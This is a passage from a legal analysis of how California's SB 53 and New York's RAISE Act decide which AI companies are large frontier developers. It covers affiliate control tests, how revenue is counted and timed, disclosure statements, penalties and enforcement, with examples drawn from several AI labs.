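The choice of test matters most for a frontier developer with little revenue and a high-revenue investor. Suppose the developer had $120 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year and the investor had $90 billion. If the investor is an affiliate, the total is $90.12 billion and the developer is a large frontier developer. If the investor is not an affiliate, and the developer has no others, the total is $120 million and it is not a large frontier developer. The table covers a developer with one class of voting shares, where several independent shareholders hold the shares the investor doesn't own and the investor has no board seats, vetoes or management contract.

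| Test of control | 12% voting | 27% voting | 49% non-voting | 51% voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to direct management and policies | Smaller | Probably smaller | Smaller | Large |
| 25 percent of a voting class | Smaller | Large | Smaller | Large |
| Majority of the votes | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller | Large |
| 10 percent presumption | Large unless rebutted | Large unless rebutted | Smaller | Large |

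If the investor holds 51 percent of the votes, the lab is a large frontier developer under every test. If the investor holds 12 percent, the lab is not a large frontier developer unless the presumption applies. Even then, the lab should be able to rebut the presumption by showing that the other shareholders choose the directors and regularly outvote the investor.

The 27 percent stake is the hardest case. The other shareholders have 73 percent of the votes, so the investor could outvote them only if they voted less than about 37 percent of their shares. That might happen at a public company with thousands of inattentive shareholders, but it is unlikely at a private lab with a dozen professional investors, so the lab in the table is probably smaller under the power-to-direct test.

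The investor with 49 percent in non-voting shares has the second-largest financial interest in the table but passes none of the tests, because control depends on who makes decisions. The result would change if a contract gave the investor the right to choose the chief executive, set the budget or appoint most of the directors. A right to block a sale of the company or the issue of new shares is weaker evidence of control, because the investor could prevent a few decisions but not make any.

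Contracts to supply computing power also raise the question of whether influence amounts to control. A cloud company that provides all of a lab's chips could stop the lab's research by cutting off the supply. California's proposed digital-assets regulation would not treat that as control, because it excludes power that comes from "a commercial contract for goods or nonmanagement services". Rule 405 has no such exclusion, but an ordinary supply contract does not give the supplier a right to direct the customer's management.

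The 25 percent test applies to "any class" of voting securities, so a separate class of shares can change the answer. Suppose the lab has issued a class of preferred shares that elects one of its seven directors, and the investor holds 60 percent of that class. The investor may have only 8 percent of all the votes in the lab, but it would control the lab under the proposed regulation because it holds more than 25 percent of a voting class. It could also meet the privacy law's test, which likewise applies to each class separately. Under the power-to-direct test, choosing one director out of seven would not normally be enough.

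Whether an investor is an affiliate matters only if its revenue would push the total above $500 million. The lab with $120 million in revenue would pass that threshold only if its affiliates had more than $380 million. An investor with $300 million would bring the total to $420 million, so counsel would not need to decide whether it controlled the lab. Two such investors would bring the total to $720 million, but only if both were affiliates.

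### xAI, X and SpaceX

The status of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is easy to determine because of its affiliates' revenue. xAI bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX is therefore xAI's parent, and X is an affiliate whether it is a subsidiary of xAI or a sister company under SpaceX.

Twitter's annual report for 2021, the last full year before Musk bought the company and later renamed it X, lists revenue of about $5.08 billion. X's revenue would have to have fallen by more than 90 percent since then to be below $500 million. SpaceX also earns billions of dollars a year from launches and satellite internet. If xAI is a frontier developer, its affiliates' revenue makes it a large one.

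Musk controlled both xAI and SpaceX before the acquisitions, so they were already under common control through him as an individual. Tesla, the carmaker that Musk runs, is less clearly under common control because he holds far less than half of its votes. Its status would depend on the test of control, but SpaceX and X have enough revenue that the question does not need to be decided.

### DeepSeek and High-Flyer

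An AI lab and a business in another industry can be affiliates because the same person controls both. For example, Liang Wenfeng co-founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund manager that trades using computer models, and set up the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in 2023 with High-Flyer's money. As long as Liang controls both companies, they are affiliates, even if High-Flyer owns no shares in DeepSeek.

High-Flyer does not publish accounts as a listed company would, so outsiders can only estimate whether its revenue would take DeepSeek over the threshold. Suppose a fund manager runs $10 billion, charges 1 percent of that each year and keeps 20 percent of the profits. The annual charge brings in $100 million. If the funds return 20 percent, or $2 billion, the manager's share of the profits adds $400 million and brings its revenue to $500 million. A lab affiliated with such a manager could therefore count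 as a large frontier developer after a good year in the markets but not after a bad one, without any change in its AI business.

The revenue test applies only to frontier developers, and DeepSeek may not be one. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common approximation of six operations per parameter per token gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or roughly 3 percent of the 10^26 threshold. V3 would not make DeepSeek a frontier developer, regardless of High-Flyer's revenue, though a much larger model could.

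### OpenAI and its Foundation

OpenAI's structure separates ownership from control. When the company restructured in October 2025, it announced that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation would hold about 26 percent of OpenAI Group, which runs the business, and Microsoft about 27 percent. Later share sales will have changed these percentages. The Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors.

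The Foundation clearly controls OpenAI Group under the power-to-direct test and under the part of California's privacy law that covers the election of directors. It would not under a test based only on majority ownership. Under the 25 percent test, the Foundation would have counted as controlling OpenAI Group in October 2025 if votes were proportional to shares, but so would Microsoft, which had more than $280 billion in revenue in its 2025 financial year. Counting shares alone would wrongly suggest that Microsoft has slightly more power over OpenAI Group than the Foundation does.

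None of this changes OpenAI's status, because its own revenue is far above $500 million. The Paypers names OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers that must register in New York. Control would matter more for a young lab that OpenAI had bought but left to operate separately. If that lab trained its own frontier model, it would be a large frontier developer from the start.

### The cloud companies that invest in Anthropic

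Amazon and Google both own part of Anthropic and supply it with computing power. According to court filings reported in March 2025, Google held about 14 percent of Anthropic, with no voting rights or board seats. Amazon has invested billions of dollars and has described its stake as a minority one, and its financial reports refer to non-voting preferred stock. Anthropic has raised more money since then, so these stakes may have changed.

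On those facts, neither Amazon nor Google controls Anthropic under any of the tests. Google's 14 percent stake is above the 10 percent at which New York presumes control, but the presumption counts only voting stock. Cloud computing agreements do not change the answer unless they also give Amazon or Google power over Anthropic's management.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a better candidate for an affiliate. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, and it has the right to elect most of Anthropic's directors. The trust would control Anthropic under the privacy law's test, and probably under the power-to-direct test as well. It has no large business, so its revenue would hardly affect the total. As with OpenAI, the answer makes no difference at present, because Anthropic's own revenue is well above $500 million.

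These arrangements would matter a great deal for a lab with less revenue. If a company with Anthropic's investors had trained a frontier model but earned only $120 million, it would not be a large frontier developer as long as Amazon and Google lacked control. That might still be true if the two together held 51 percent of the votes but neither held a majority alone. The state would have to show that they acted together or that one of them could direct the company.

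### Government investors

State-owned investors raise a problem specific to New York's list of persons, which ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". A foreign finance ministry is a government body, so it does not fit anywhere on the list. If it is not a person, it cannot be an affiliate, and its revenue does not count even if it owns all of a lab.

A state-owned company is harder to classify. The more natural reading is that it counts as a person, because the Act lists companies without excluding those that belong to governments. On this reading, the phrase "any other nongovernmental organization" describes only organizations that the list does not name. But the word "other" suggests that everything earlier in the list is nongovernmental too. If so, a company that a government owns and runs might not be a person, and it could train a frontier model without becoming a frontier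 developer. That result is hard to reconcile with a law about catastrophic risk.

Under that reading, sister companies can still be affiliates. Suppose a foreign government owns a lab with $80 million in revenue and an airline with $12 billion. The government is not a person under the Act, but the lab and the airline both are. An affiliate must be a person "under common control" with the developer, but the definition does not require the controller to be a person. Read literally, it makes the airline an affiliate, and the airline's revenue makes the lab a large frontier developer. If the government also owns many of its country's banks and oil companies, the lab could have hundreds of affiliates.

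A developer could respond that the legislature would not have excluded the government itself but counted every business it owns. The state could answer that a government-backed lab is the kind of well-resourced developer the revenue test is meant to identify. The state's argument is closer to the words of the definition, but DIGIT would help developers by settling the point in a rule.

California's SB 53 offers less guidance because it has no list of persons to interpret. Its affiliate definition would apply in the same way to a state-owned airline, but the government that owns the airline would be a "person" only if a court thought the legislature meant the word to include a foreign state.

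Most government investment in AI companies does not raise these questions. State-backed Gulf investors, such as MGX of Abu Dhabi and the Qatar Investment Authority, have bought minority stakes in American labs alongside private investors. An investor that cannot direct the lab's management is not an affiliate, whether or not New York would call it a person.

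## Counting annual gross revenues and fixing the year

After listing the developer and its affiliates, counsel adds up their revenue. Neither the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) nor the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* defines "annual gross revenues". Law-firm summaries such as DLA Piper's repeat the phrase without explaining how to calculate it. As of December 2026, neither DIGIT nor any California agency appears to have published instructions for counting revenue under these laws.

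DIGIT could still settle the meaning in New York by making a rule. In California, an earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power, according to an Assembly committee analysis.

### What the wording makes clear

Both laws count revenue from every line of business, so a group's sales of groceries or insurance count as much as its sales of AI. The combined total must be "in excess of" $500 million, so a group with exactly $500 million does not meet the test. Because the figure is "gross", a company can't subtract wages, chips, electricity or any other cost. A lab with $600 million in revenue therefore counts as a large developer even if it loses $3 billion.

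Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act adjusts the $500 million threshold for inflation. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, $500 million will buy in ten years what about $372 million buys today, so the test will gradually apply to smaller companies. By contrast, the revenue threshold in California's consumer privacy law began at $25 million and rises with inflation. It has been $26.625 million since January 2025, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*.

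### Worldwide sales

The privacy law is the closest guide to whether sales outside the state count, because its threshold also uses the term "annual gross revenues". Companies commenting on the regulations under an earlier version of that law asked whether to count only their California revenue. The California Attorney General replied that the statute did not limit the threshold to revenue generated in California or from its residents, and that a regulation adding such a limit would be inconsistent with it. SB 53 has no such limit either. The reply does not bind a court interpreting SB 53, but the same office enforces both laws and would probably take the same view.

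For its small-company exemption, the New York DFS cybersecurity regulation counts affiliates' revenue only from business in New York. One of its tests for the largest companies counts the relevant affiliates' revenue "no matter where located". The RAISE Act contains neither the New York limit nor the phrase "no matter where located". The ordinary meaning of a company's gross revenues is all of them, and the Act's one territorial limit concerns where models are developed, deployed or operated, though a company could argue that the missing wording leaves the question open.

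The worldwide reading is better, partly because counting only in-state sales would produce odd results. California has about 14 percent of the American economy and New York about 8 percent. A lab whose sales followed those shares would need about $3.6 billion in national sales to earn $500 million in California, and about $6.3 billion to earn it in New York. Many labs would count as large in only one state, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two laws as using the same revenue threshold.

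An overseas group also has to convert its revenue into dollars, and neither law specifies an exchange rate. Revenue of 3.6 billion yuan is about $507 million at 7.1 yuan to the dollar and about $493 million at 7.3. The sensible choice is the average rate over the test year, which companies commonly use to translate revenue in their accounts.

### Investment, interest, refunds and grants

Money from investors is not revenue. A lab that sells $2 billion of its own shares and earns $40 million from customers has $40 million in revenue, whatever its valuation. A loan is not revenue either, because the lab has to pay it back.

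The amount a company bills in a year can also differ from its revenue, though Infobae describes the companies with the heaviest duties as those that bill more than $500 million a year. If a customer pays $24 million on 1 October 2026 for a year of service, standard accounting rules count only $6 million as 2026 revenue, because the lab has delivered only three months of service by the end of that year. The other $18 million is 2027 revenue. A count based on cash received would put all $24 million in 2026.

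Neither law requires a particular accounting standard. American companies generally use US generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), and many foreign companies use International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). Both generally record revenue when a company delivers what it sold. The laws seem best read as relying on the accounts a company already keeps, since auditors can check them and the company cannot easily choose a different method just for this test.

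It is harder to say whether interest counts. A lab with $10 billion in the bank at 4 percent earns $400 million a year in interest. If it also has $150 million in sales, its revenue exceeds $500 million only if the interest counts. An ordinary company usually reports interest on spare cash as other income, separate from revenue from customers. The federal Small Business Administration (SBA), whose size rules decide which companies qualify as small businesses, expressly counts interest and dividends. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't mention them. The lab has the better argument that its revenue is $150 million, but a state could reply that "gross revenues" covers income from every source. If the affiliate is a bank, the interest it charges borrowers is part of its normal business and should count.

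Annual gross revenues probably exclude refunds, despite the word "gross." A lab that sells $515 million of services and refunds $20 million to dissatisfied customers would normally report $495 million in revenue. The SBA also subtracts returns. A state could argue for counting the full $515 million, but that would include money the lab had no right to keep.

Whether government money counts as revenue depends on what the government gets for it. If an agency pays a lab to test a model, the payment is revenue from a customer. A grant that supports the lab's own research looks less like revenue, although not all companies account for grants the same way.

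A nonprofit lab's status could depend on whether donations count as revenue. Nonprofits normally record them that way in their accounts and federal tax filings. If "revenues" has the same meaning here, a nonprofit that received $520 million in donations and had no customers would be over the threshold. The privacy law doesn't settle the question because it applies only to for-profit businesses. Counting donations would fit the aim of covering well-resourced developers, but many readers would not think of a gift as gross revenue. The question is a good candidate for a DIGIT rule.

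### Sales through a cloud company

Many customers use a lab's models through a cloud company, which charges them and keeps part of the price. The lab's revenue from these sales depends on which company is the seller. Under GAAP and IFRS, a company that controls a service before the customer receives it is the "principal" and records the full price, while a company that only arranges the sale is an "agent" and records its fee.

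If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $30, there are two ways to record the lab's side of the sale:

- Gross reporting: the lab is the principal. It records $100 in revenue and the cloud company's $30 as an expense.
- Net reporting: the cloud company is the principal and the lab is its supplier. The lab records $70 in revenue.

According to press reports, OpenAI counted only its share of the revenue when Microsoft sold OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, while Anthropic counted the full amount that customers paid for its models through Amazon and Google. Both treatments could be correct if the contracts gave the labs different degrees of control over the service. The difference makes the two companies' revenues harder to compare, but both are far above $500 million by either method.

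The difference between gross and net reporting could determine whether a lab near the $500 million threshold exceeds it. For example, a lab might have $380 million in direct sales, while customers pay another $150 million through an unrelated cloud company that keeps 30 percent. Its revenue would be $530 million under gross reporting and $485 million under net reporting.

Gross revenue is a company's own revenue before it subtracts its costs, so the term does not always require gross reporting, although a state might argue that it does. The $45 million that the cloud company keeps is part of the lab's gross revenue only if the lab is the seller, because it is then a cost that the lab cannot subtract. The accounting treatment should therefore determine what counts under the law, provided that the accounts describe the contract correctly.

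Franchises raise a similar problem, because a franchisor usually receives a share of sales that another business makes. Kagan (2020) reported that commenters asked how a franchisor should calculate its revenue for the privacy law's threshold. California's Attorney General answered that the office needed to analyze the question further before it could propose specific guidance. The privacy law therefore doesn't provide a ready answer for labs and their cloud partners.

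The method would matter much less if the lab and the cloud company were affiliates, because the cloud company's revenue would also count. The total would include the full $150 million that customers paid, whichever company recorded it.

### Sales between affiliates

Sales between affiliates also raise the question of whether to count the same group's money more than once. For example, a lab might sell $450 million of services to outside customers and rent computing power for $80 million from a sister company that has no other customers. Adding the two companies' revenues gives $530 million. Their common parent's consolidated accounts, which present the group as if it were one company, would leave out the $80 million internal sale and report $450 million. The lab would therefore exceed the $500 million threshold only if the internal sale were counted.

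The case for $530 million is that the sister company has $80 million in gross revenues and neither statute provides for removing any of it. The SBA, by contrast, adds the receipts of affiliates together but expressly excludes sales between them. A state could argue that the two legislatures would have written a similar exclusion if they had wanted one, and that adding separate totals is simple.

The case for $450 million rests on the word "collectively". The test applies to the combined revenue of the developer and its affiliates, and they received $450 million from outside the group. The other $80 million only moved from one part of the group to another. If the lab had owned the computers itself, nobody would put its revenue at $530 million.

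Counting internal sales could also put a much smaller business over the $500 million threshold. If a lab sells all its services to its own sales subsidiary for $250 million, and the subsidiary resells them to customers for $300 million, their separate revenues add up to $550 million, although customers paid only $300 million. A second internal reseller would raise the total again without adding a customer.

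For these reasons, the consolidated method is the better way to read the test. It excludes only sales between companies in the group. If the sister company also rented $60 million of computing power to outsiders, the total would be $510 million and the lab would be a large frontier developer.

However, published consolidated accounts may not contain the right total. Two affiliates owned by the same individual may have no parent company to consolidate them. Some investment funds also report their stakes in companies at market value instead of adding those companies' revenue to their own. In either case, counsel would have to combine the separate accounts and remove sales between the affiliates.

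### When the company's financial year is different

Both laws refer to the "preceding calendar year", so the relevant period is 1 January to 31 December, even for a company whose financial year ends on another date, such as Microsoft (30 June). DFS's cybersecurity regulation uses fiscal years, which suggests that New York chose calendar years deliberately in the RAISE Act.

A company whose financial year ends in June can calculate its calendar-year revenue by adding the second half of one financial year to the first half of the next. Suppose its group had revenue of $200 million from July to December 2025, $240 million from January to June 2026 and $290 million from July to December 2026. Its annual report for the year to June 2026 would show $440 million, but its revenue for calendar 2026 would be $530 million, which would make its frontier developer large in 2027.

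A company whose financial year ends in January or February, for example, needs monthly records because its quarters do not match calendar quarters. This is extra work but not a serious obstacle for a group with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

### Run rate and fast growth

AI companies often announce a run rate, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The legal test instead uses the actual revenue of the company and its affiliates during the calendar year. The two figures can be far apart when a company is growing quickly.

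If a lab with no affiliates has $10 million in revenue in January 2026 and grows by 20 percent a month, its December revenue is $10 million × 1.2^11, or about $74.3 million. That is an annual run rate of about $892 million, but the lab's total revenue for 2026 is only about $396 million. Because that total is below $500 million, the lab is not a large frontier developer in 2027.

The lab's revenue during 2027 cannot change its status that year. If growth continued at the same pace, the lab would earn about $3.5 billion in 2027 and still be a smaller frontier developer until the end of December. The table shows when the lab would pass $500 million under several possible tests.

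| Measure | When the lab passes $500 million |
|---|---|
| Run rate | September 2026 |
| Revenue over the previous twelve months | February 2027 |
| Revenue since 1 January 2027 | May 2027 |
| Calendar-year total, the test in both laws | With its 2027 revenue, so it becomes large on 1 January 2028 |

The lab's status changes 15 months after the end of the month in which its run rate passed $500 million. Growth this fast is unusual but has happened. Anthropic said in September 2025 that its run rate had risen from about $1 billion at the start of that year to more than $5 billion in August, which is growth of more than 20 percent a month.

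A test based on run rate would respond sooner but be less stable. One large contract could push a company over the threshold one month, and the company could fall below it again the next. Under the calendar-year test, a developer whose affiliates stay the same keeps one status for the whole year. This also helps the developer know its status before a training run, and the California Department of Technology must consider in its review whether developers can do so.

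### The first test years and a fall in revenue

A frontier developer's 2025 revenue determined whether it counted as large in 2026, SB 53's first year. Its 2026 revenue determines whether it counts as large in 2027, the RAISE Act's first year and SB 53's second. From 2027 on, a developer covered by both laws should have the same status in each state, unless the states interpret "control" or "annual gross revenues" differently.

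According to National Law Review, New York's DFS directs large frontier developers to register by 1 January 2027, the day after the test year ends. Companies usually need weeks to finish their December accounts, and audits take longer. A group that expects $900 million in revenue will know it is over the threshold, but one that expects $498 million will have to decide from estimates, because the Act gives it no grace period to finish the count.

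A lab can lose its status as a large frontier developer. If a lab and its affiliates have $700 million in revenue in 2026 and $420 million in 2027, the lab is large throughout 2027 and becomes a smaller frontier developer on 1 January 2028. If revenue then recovers to $560 million in 2028, the lab is large again in 2029. It remains liable for penalties for any duty it failed to meet in 2027.

One year of unusually high revenue is therefore enough to make a frontier developer "large." Neither AI law averages revenue over several years or excludes a temporary jump. DFS's cybersecurity regulation does exclude one, because it requires two years above its threshold.

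### When a larger group buys the lab

The calendar-year test is less predictable if a developer's affiliates change during the year. Suppose a lab that has trained a frontier model had $60 million in revenue in 2026, so it was a smaller frontier developer on 1 January 2027. In March 2027, a corporate group that had $10 billion in revenue in 2026 buys the whole lab. The lab now has affiliates with far more than $500 million in revenue, but they were not its affiliates when they earned that money.

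There are at least three ways to read the statutes. One is to count the preceding year's revenues of whichever companies are the lab's affiliates on a given day. Under this reading, the lab's total for 2026 rises from $60 million to $10.06 billion when the purchase closes, and the lab immediately becomes a large frontier developer.

Under another reading, whether the lab is large depends on the affiliates it has on 1 January each year. The lab would therefore not become large until 1 January 2028. The third reading counts an affiliate's revenue only for the period when it was an affiliate. The lab would also become large on 1 January 2028 under this reading, because the group would earn several billion dollars between the purchase and the end of 2027.

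The second and third readings give different answers if the purchase happens late in the year. The table assumes that the lab's revenue and the group's revenue each stay about the same from year to year.

| Reading | Purchase in March 2027 | Purchase on 31 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Current affiliates, on any day | Large from the purchase | Large from the purchase |
| Affiliates on 1 January | Large from 1 January 2028 | Large from 1 January 2028 |
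| Revenue only while affiliated | Large from 1 January 2028 | Large from 1 January 2029 |

In the last case, only one day of the group's revenue, about $27 million, would count for 2027. The total would be about $87 million, so the lab would not be a large frontier developer at any time in 2028, even though it would belong to a group with $10 billion in annual revenue all year. This is a strong reason to reject the third reading.

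It is harder to choose between the other two. The privacy law, as a 2023 bill in the California Legislature restated it, uses a fixed date, testing a company's revenue for the preceding calendar year "As of January 1 of the calendar year". SB 53 uses much of the same wording but has no measuring date. A developer could argue that an annual test implies a measuring date, and that a company needs time to write a framework before the law penalises it for not having one.

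The text better supports counting the acquirer's revenue as soon as it buys the lab. Both laws define a large frontier developer as one that "together with its affiliates" had enough revenue, and a company that controls the lab is plainly its affiliate after the purchase. Only the revenue has to come from the preceding year. This reading also fits California's aim of covering well-resourced developers, because the lab can draw on its new corporate group's money as soon as the group decides to provide it. The SBA's size rules do this explicitly, counting a newly acquired affiliate's receipts for the entire measurement period, including the part before the acquisition. Neither AI law has such a provision, which makes their meaning less certain.

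The buyer and the lab know about the purchase before it closes, so the cautious course is to have the framework ready to publish and the New York disclosure statement ready to file on the closing date. If they waited until January 2028 and a court adopted the immediate reading, they could face penalties for about nine months of missed duties.

The same issue arises when a lab buys another company. If a lab with $300 million in 2026 revenue buys a software company that had $250 million, the software company becomes an affiliate and, on the immediate reading, brings the total to $550 million. If the lab buys only the software and the customer contracts, the 2026 revenue still belongs to the seller. The lab would count what it earns from those contracts after the purchase, and that revenue would first affect its status in the following year.

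## Declaring, recording and checking a developer's status

Once a company concludes that it is a large frontier developer, it must begin carrying out its duties under the California and New York laws. New York also requires it to tell DIGIT who it is and who owns it. Neither law requires a company that concludes it is below the threshold to report that conclusion.

### Self-assessment in California

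SB 53 gives no agency the job of deciding which companies are large frontier developers. None of the state bodies with a role under the law keeps a register of them or has to approve a company's conclusion about its own status. By contrast, California requires data brokers, which sell personal information about people they have no direct relationship with, to register with the state every year.

The European Union's AI Act takes a third approach. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model meets the computing threshold, and the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative.

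A company's conduct in California still gives some evidence of whether it considers itself a large developer. If it does, it will carry out the extra duties, which include publishing a frontier AI framework and putting risk summaries in its transparency reports. The internal-use summaries are confidential, so a journalist can't use a public-records request to find out which companies send them.

Publishing a safety framework or risk assessment doesn't prove that a company is a large developer, because several AI companies published such documents before SB 53 existed. A company close to the threshold may also publish a framework as a precaution, with little legal risk, since the penalty for failing to follow one applies only to large developers. A document that cites SB 53 and covers its ten required subjects is better evidence of large developer status than a general safety policy. The absence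 of a framework is harder to interpret, because the company may have trained no frontier model, have too little revenue, or be breaking the law.

### New York's disclosure statement

Section 1428 of the RAISE Act, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), forbids large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The prohibition begins "Except as otherwise provided in this section", but the section contains no exceptions.

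The statement must identify:

- the developer and every name under which it does business;
- its principal address and each of its offices in New York;
- certain current and former owners;
- three contacts, who answer questions from DIGIT and other government bodies.

An official could not recalculate the developer's status from these items, because they include no revenue figure, no computing estimate and no list of subsidiaries. But the statement must also contain "all the information required by the office", so DIGIT could ask for the calculation on its form.

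A developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the frontier model is transferred or there is a material change to the information in the statement. For example, if a venture fund buys 6 percent of a lab, the lab should probably renew then, because the fund would belong on the list of owners. The Act does not define a material change or specify how many days a developer has to report one. It also does not specify how a developer leaves the register if its revenue falls below the threshold.

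DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The rest of a disclosure statement might not stay private, because the Act's exemption from public-records requests does not mention these statements. If someone asked the state for a developer's list of owners, the developer would have to rely on a general exemption, such as the one for trade secrets, to keep it private.

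### Which owners to list

If the developer or its ultimate parent is a private company, the statement must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5 percent of the developer. The Act does not define a beneficial owner, but the term usually means the person who benefits from the shares or controls them, even if they are in another name. The developer must also list former owners who held such an interest during the preceding five years. For example, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX held about 8 percent of Anthropic until its bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024. If Anthropic files in December 2026, the five-year period would start in December 2021, so its list would probably have to include FTX.

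If the ultimate parent is publicly traded, the threshold for naming an owner is 50 percent. A lab wholly owned by a publicly traded company with thousands of small shareholders could therefore name no owners outside the corporate group.

The two rules overlap when a private lab has a publicly traded parent. Suppose a public company owns 60 percent of a lab, a private fund owns 30 percent and employees hold small stakes in the rest. Because the lab is privately held, the 5 percent rule would require it to list both the public company and the fund. But because its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the 50 percent rule would require it to list only the public company. The wording refers to "such owner" without making clear which owner it means. Until DIGIT explains the rule, the lab should list both, since the longer list satisfies either reading.

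A list of owners is only a starting point for finding affiliates, because it records the size of each owner's interest, while affiliation depends on control. An investor with 49 percent in non-voting shares would appear on the list without necessarily being an affiliate. A founder with 3 percent of the shares and most of the votes would control the developer, but might not appear if "interest" means a financial stake. The list also leaves out companies that the developer controls and those that share a controller with it, so an official who sees a founder's name would still have to find out what other businesses the founder controls.

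### Sharing the state's costs

Large frontier developers must pay DFS's costs of administering the Act "in pro rata shares". The Ukrainian financial news site Finance.ua reported in *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* that New York's budget includes $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to carry out the Act. DFS could charge developers more or less than that amount.

The Act does not specify what the shares should be proportional to. If ten developers divided $10.4 million equally, each would pay $1.04 million. If they divided it in proportion to revenue and had $1 trillion in combined revenue, a lab with $600 million would pay only $6,240. The choice hardly matters to the largest companies but would matter more to a lab just over the threshold.

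Registered developers also pay more when others fail to register. If only eight of the ten filed, an equal share would rise from $1.04 million to $1.3 million. A registered developer therefore has a small financial reason to tell DIGIT about a competitor that should have filed.

### The portal and DIGIT's guidance

New York announced in September 2026 that registration would begin in November. According to the radio station WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, the announcement also named Marc Gilman as deputy director for the RAISE Act and DIGIT's first full-time hire. Finance.ua describes him as a former general counsel and compliance chief at Theta Lake, which sells security and compliance software.

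According to National Law Review, a developer must set up access to the portal, confirm that the person filing is authorized to act for it, and submit the disclosure information. The 1 January 2027 registration deadline follows from the Act, while the 30-day deadline for internal-use summaries comes from DFS guidance. The first full quarter under the Act ends on 31 March 2027, so a summary for it would be due on 30 April. National Law Review advises developers to confirm which reporting period applies.

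If a company registers before the test year ends based on a forecast, and its group then finishes the year below $500 million, the company should tell DIGIT. Otherwise it would remain on a public list of large developers by mistake.

### The company that never files

New York's register depends on each company determining its own status correctly. Suppose a lab and its subsidiaries have $470 million in revenue. The lab's founder also controls a software company with $45 million in revenue, but the lab's counsel has overlooked that company. The correct total is $515 million, but the lab believes it is below the threshold and does not register. DIGIT therefore never receives the list of owners that might have led it to the software company. Outsiders cannot infer an error from the lab's absence from the public list, because most companies have no duty to file, and they could not tell an honest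 mistake from deliberate evasion.

The lab could still face a penalty for an honest mistake about its status. After notice and a hearing, DIGIT may charge $1,000 for each day that an entity fails to file a required disclosure statement or to correct false information in one, plus any unpaid share of the state's costs. The Act does not require DIGIT to prove intent, and its exception for reasonable statements made in good faith covers statements about catastrophic risk and frameworks, not mistakes about status. DIGIT may choose not to impose the penalty, because the Act permits it but does not require it.

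A full year without a statement would cost $365,000, or about 0.07 percent of $500 million in revenue. The Attorney General's separate penalties are a greater risk. A disclosure statement is arguably a document that a large developer must "transmit", so failing to file it could lead to one of those penalties as well as the daily charge. A company that has misjudged its status has probably also failed to publish a framework.

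The daily penalty clause uses the phrase "large frontier model", which the Act doesn't define. It probably means a frontier model whose developer is a large frontier developer. It could also mean an especially big model, but nobody could apply that reading because the Act gives no size at which a frontier model becomes large.

The clause's other vague phrase, "any person", could matter if a developer is outside the United States. If a French lab failed to register as required and its sales subsidiary ran the model in Manhattan, DIGIT might argue that the legislature wrote "any person" so that the state could penalize someone it can easily reach, such as the subsidiary.

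But the French lab is the one required to file, so the better reading is that the lab pays the penalty and the subsidiary, like a cloud host, does not. A cautious cloud company could still check DIGIT's public list and, if the developer isn't on it, ask the developer why.

### What officials could check

Publicly traded companies are the easiest to check. Their reports to the SEC include revenue and usually a list of significant subsidiaries, although an official may have to convert fiscal-year figures to calendar years.

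Private companies disclose much less. A company that raises money privately in the United States often files a short notice called Form D, which includes a choice of revenue ranges. But the highest range is "over $100,000,000", and the company may decline to answer. If a lab later sells shares to the public, its prospectus will contain accounts for earlier years, which could show that it should have registered long before. American nonprofits generally have to make public their annual tax returns, which list revenue and related organizations.

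An announced run rate can also be a useful lead. Suppose a lab announces in early July that it earned $100 million in June, a run rate of $1.2 billion a year. If its monthly revenue does not fall, it will earn at least $600 million from July to December alone. The announcement would justify a letter asking for the calendar-year total, though it would not prove that the lab will pass the $500 million threshold.

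DIGIT can use incident reports to find developers that have not registered. Smaller frontier developers must send these reports too, and a company that sends one is telling DIGIT that it considers itself a frontier developer. If the company is not on the register, DIGIT can ask how it concluded that its revenue was below $500 million. Transparency reports allow a similar check, since a report with only the seven basic items suggests that the company regards itself as a smaller frontier developer. Both checks would miss a company that keeps its model in-house and has no incident.

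The state-backed New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University is less likely to find an error about revenue. According to Infobae, it will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the center can study only what companies disclose publicly. A lab that considers itself below the $500 million threshold may have published no framework to review, and its accounts are probably private.

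An employee may know facts that no public document contains. In September 2026, New York Attorney General James asked people with knowledge of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to use her office's confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*. An accountant could use it to report that a lab had left an affiliate's revenue out of its total. The RAISE Act does not protect the accountant from retaliation, but section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. In California, SB 53's protections cover safety staff and would usually exclude an accountant, but the state's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees in any department who report suspected violations to the government.

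Once an attorney general has grounds for suspicion, investigators can subpoena records that are not public, such as monthly accounts, shareholder agreements and invoices for computing power. The RAISE Act itself does not expressly let DIGIT inspect an unregistered company's books, so DIGIT may need the Attorney General's help in a disputed case.

### The Attorney General's AI unit

The AI enforcement unit that James announced on 17 November 2026 is called the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead it, according to EconoTimes. *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the unit will be part of that division and work closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology.

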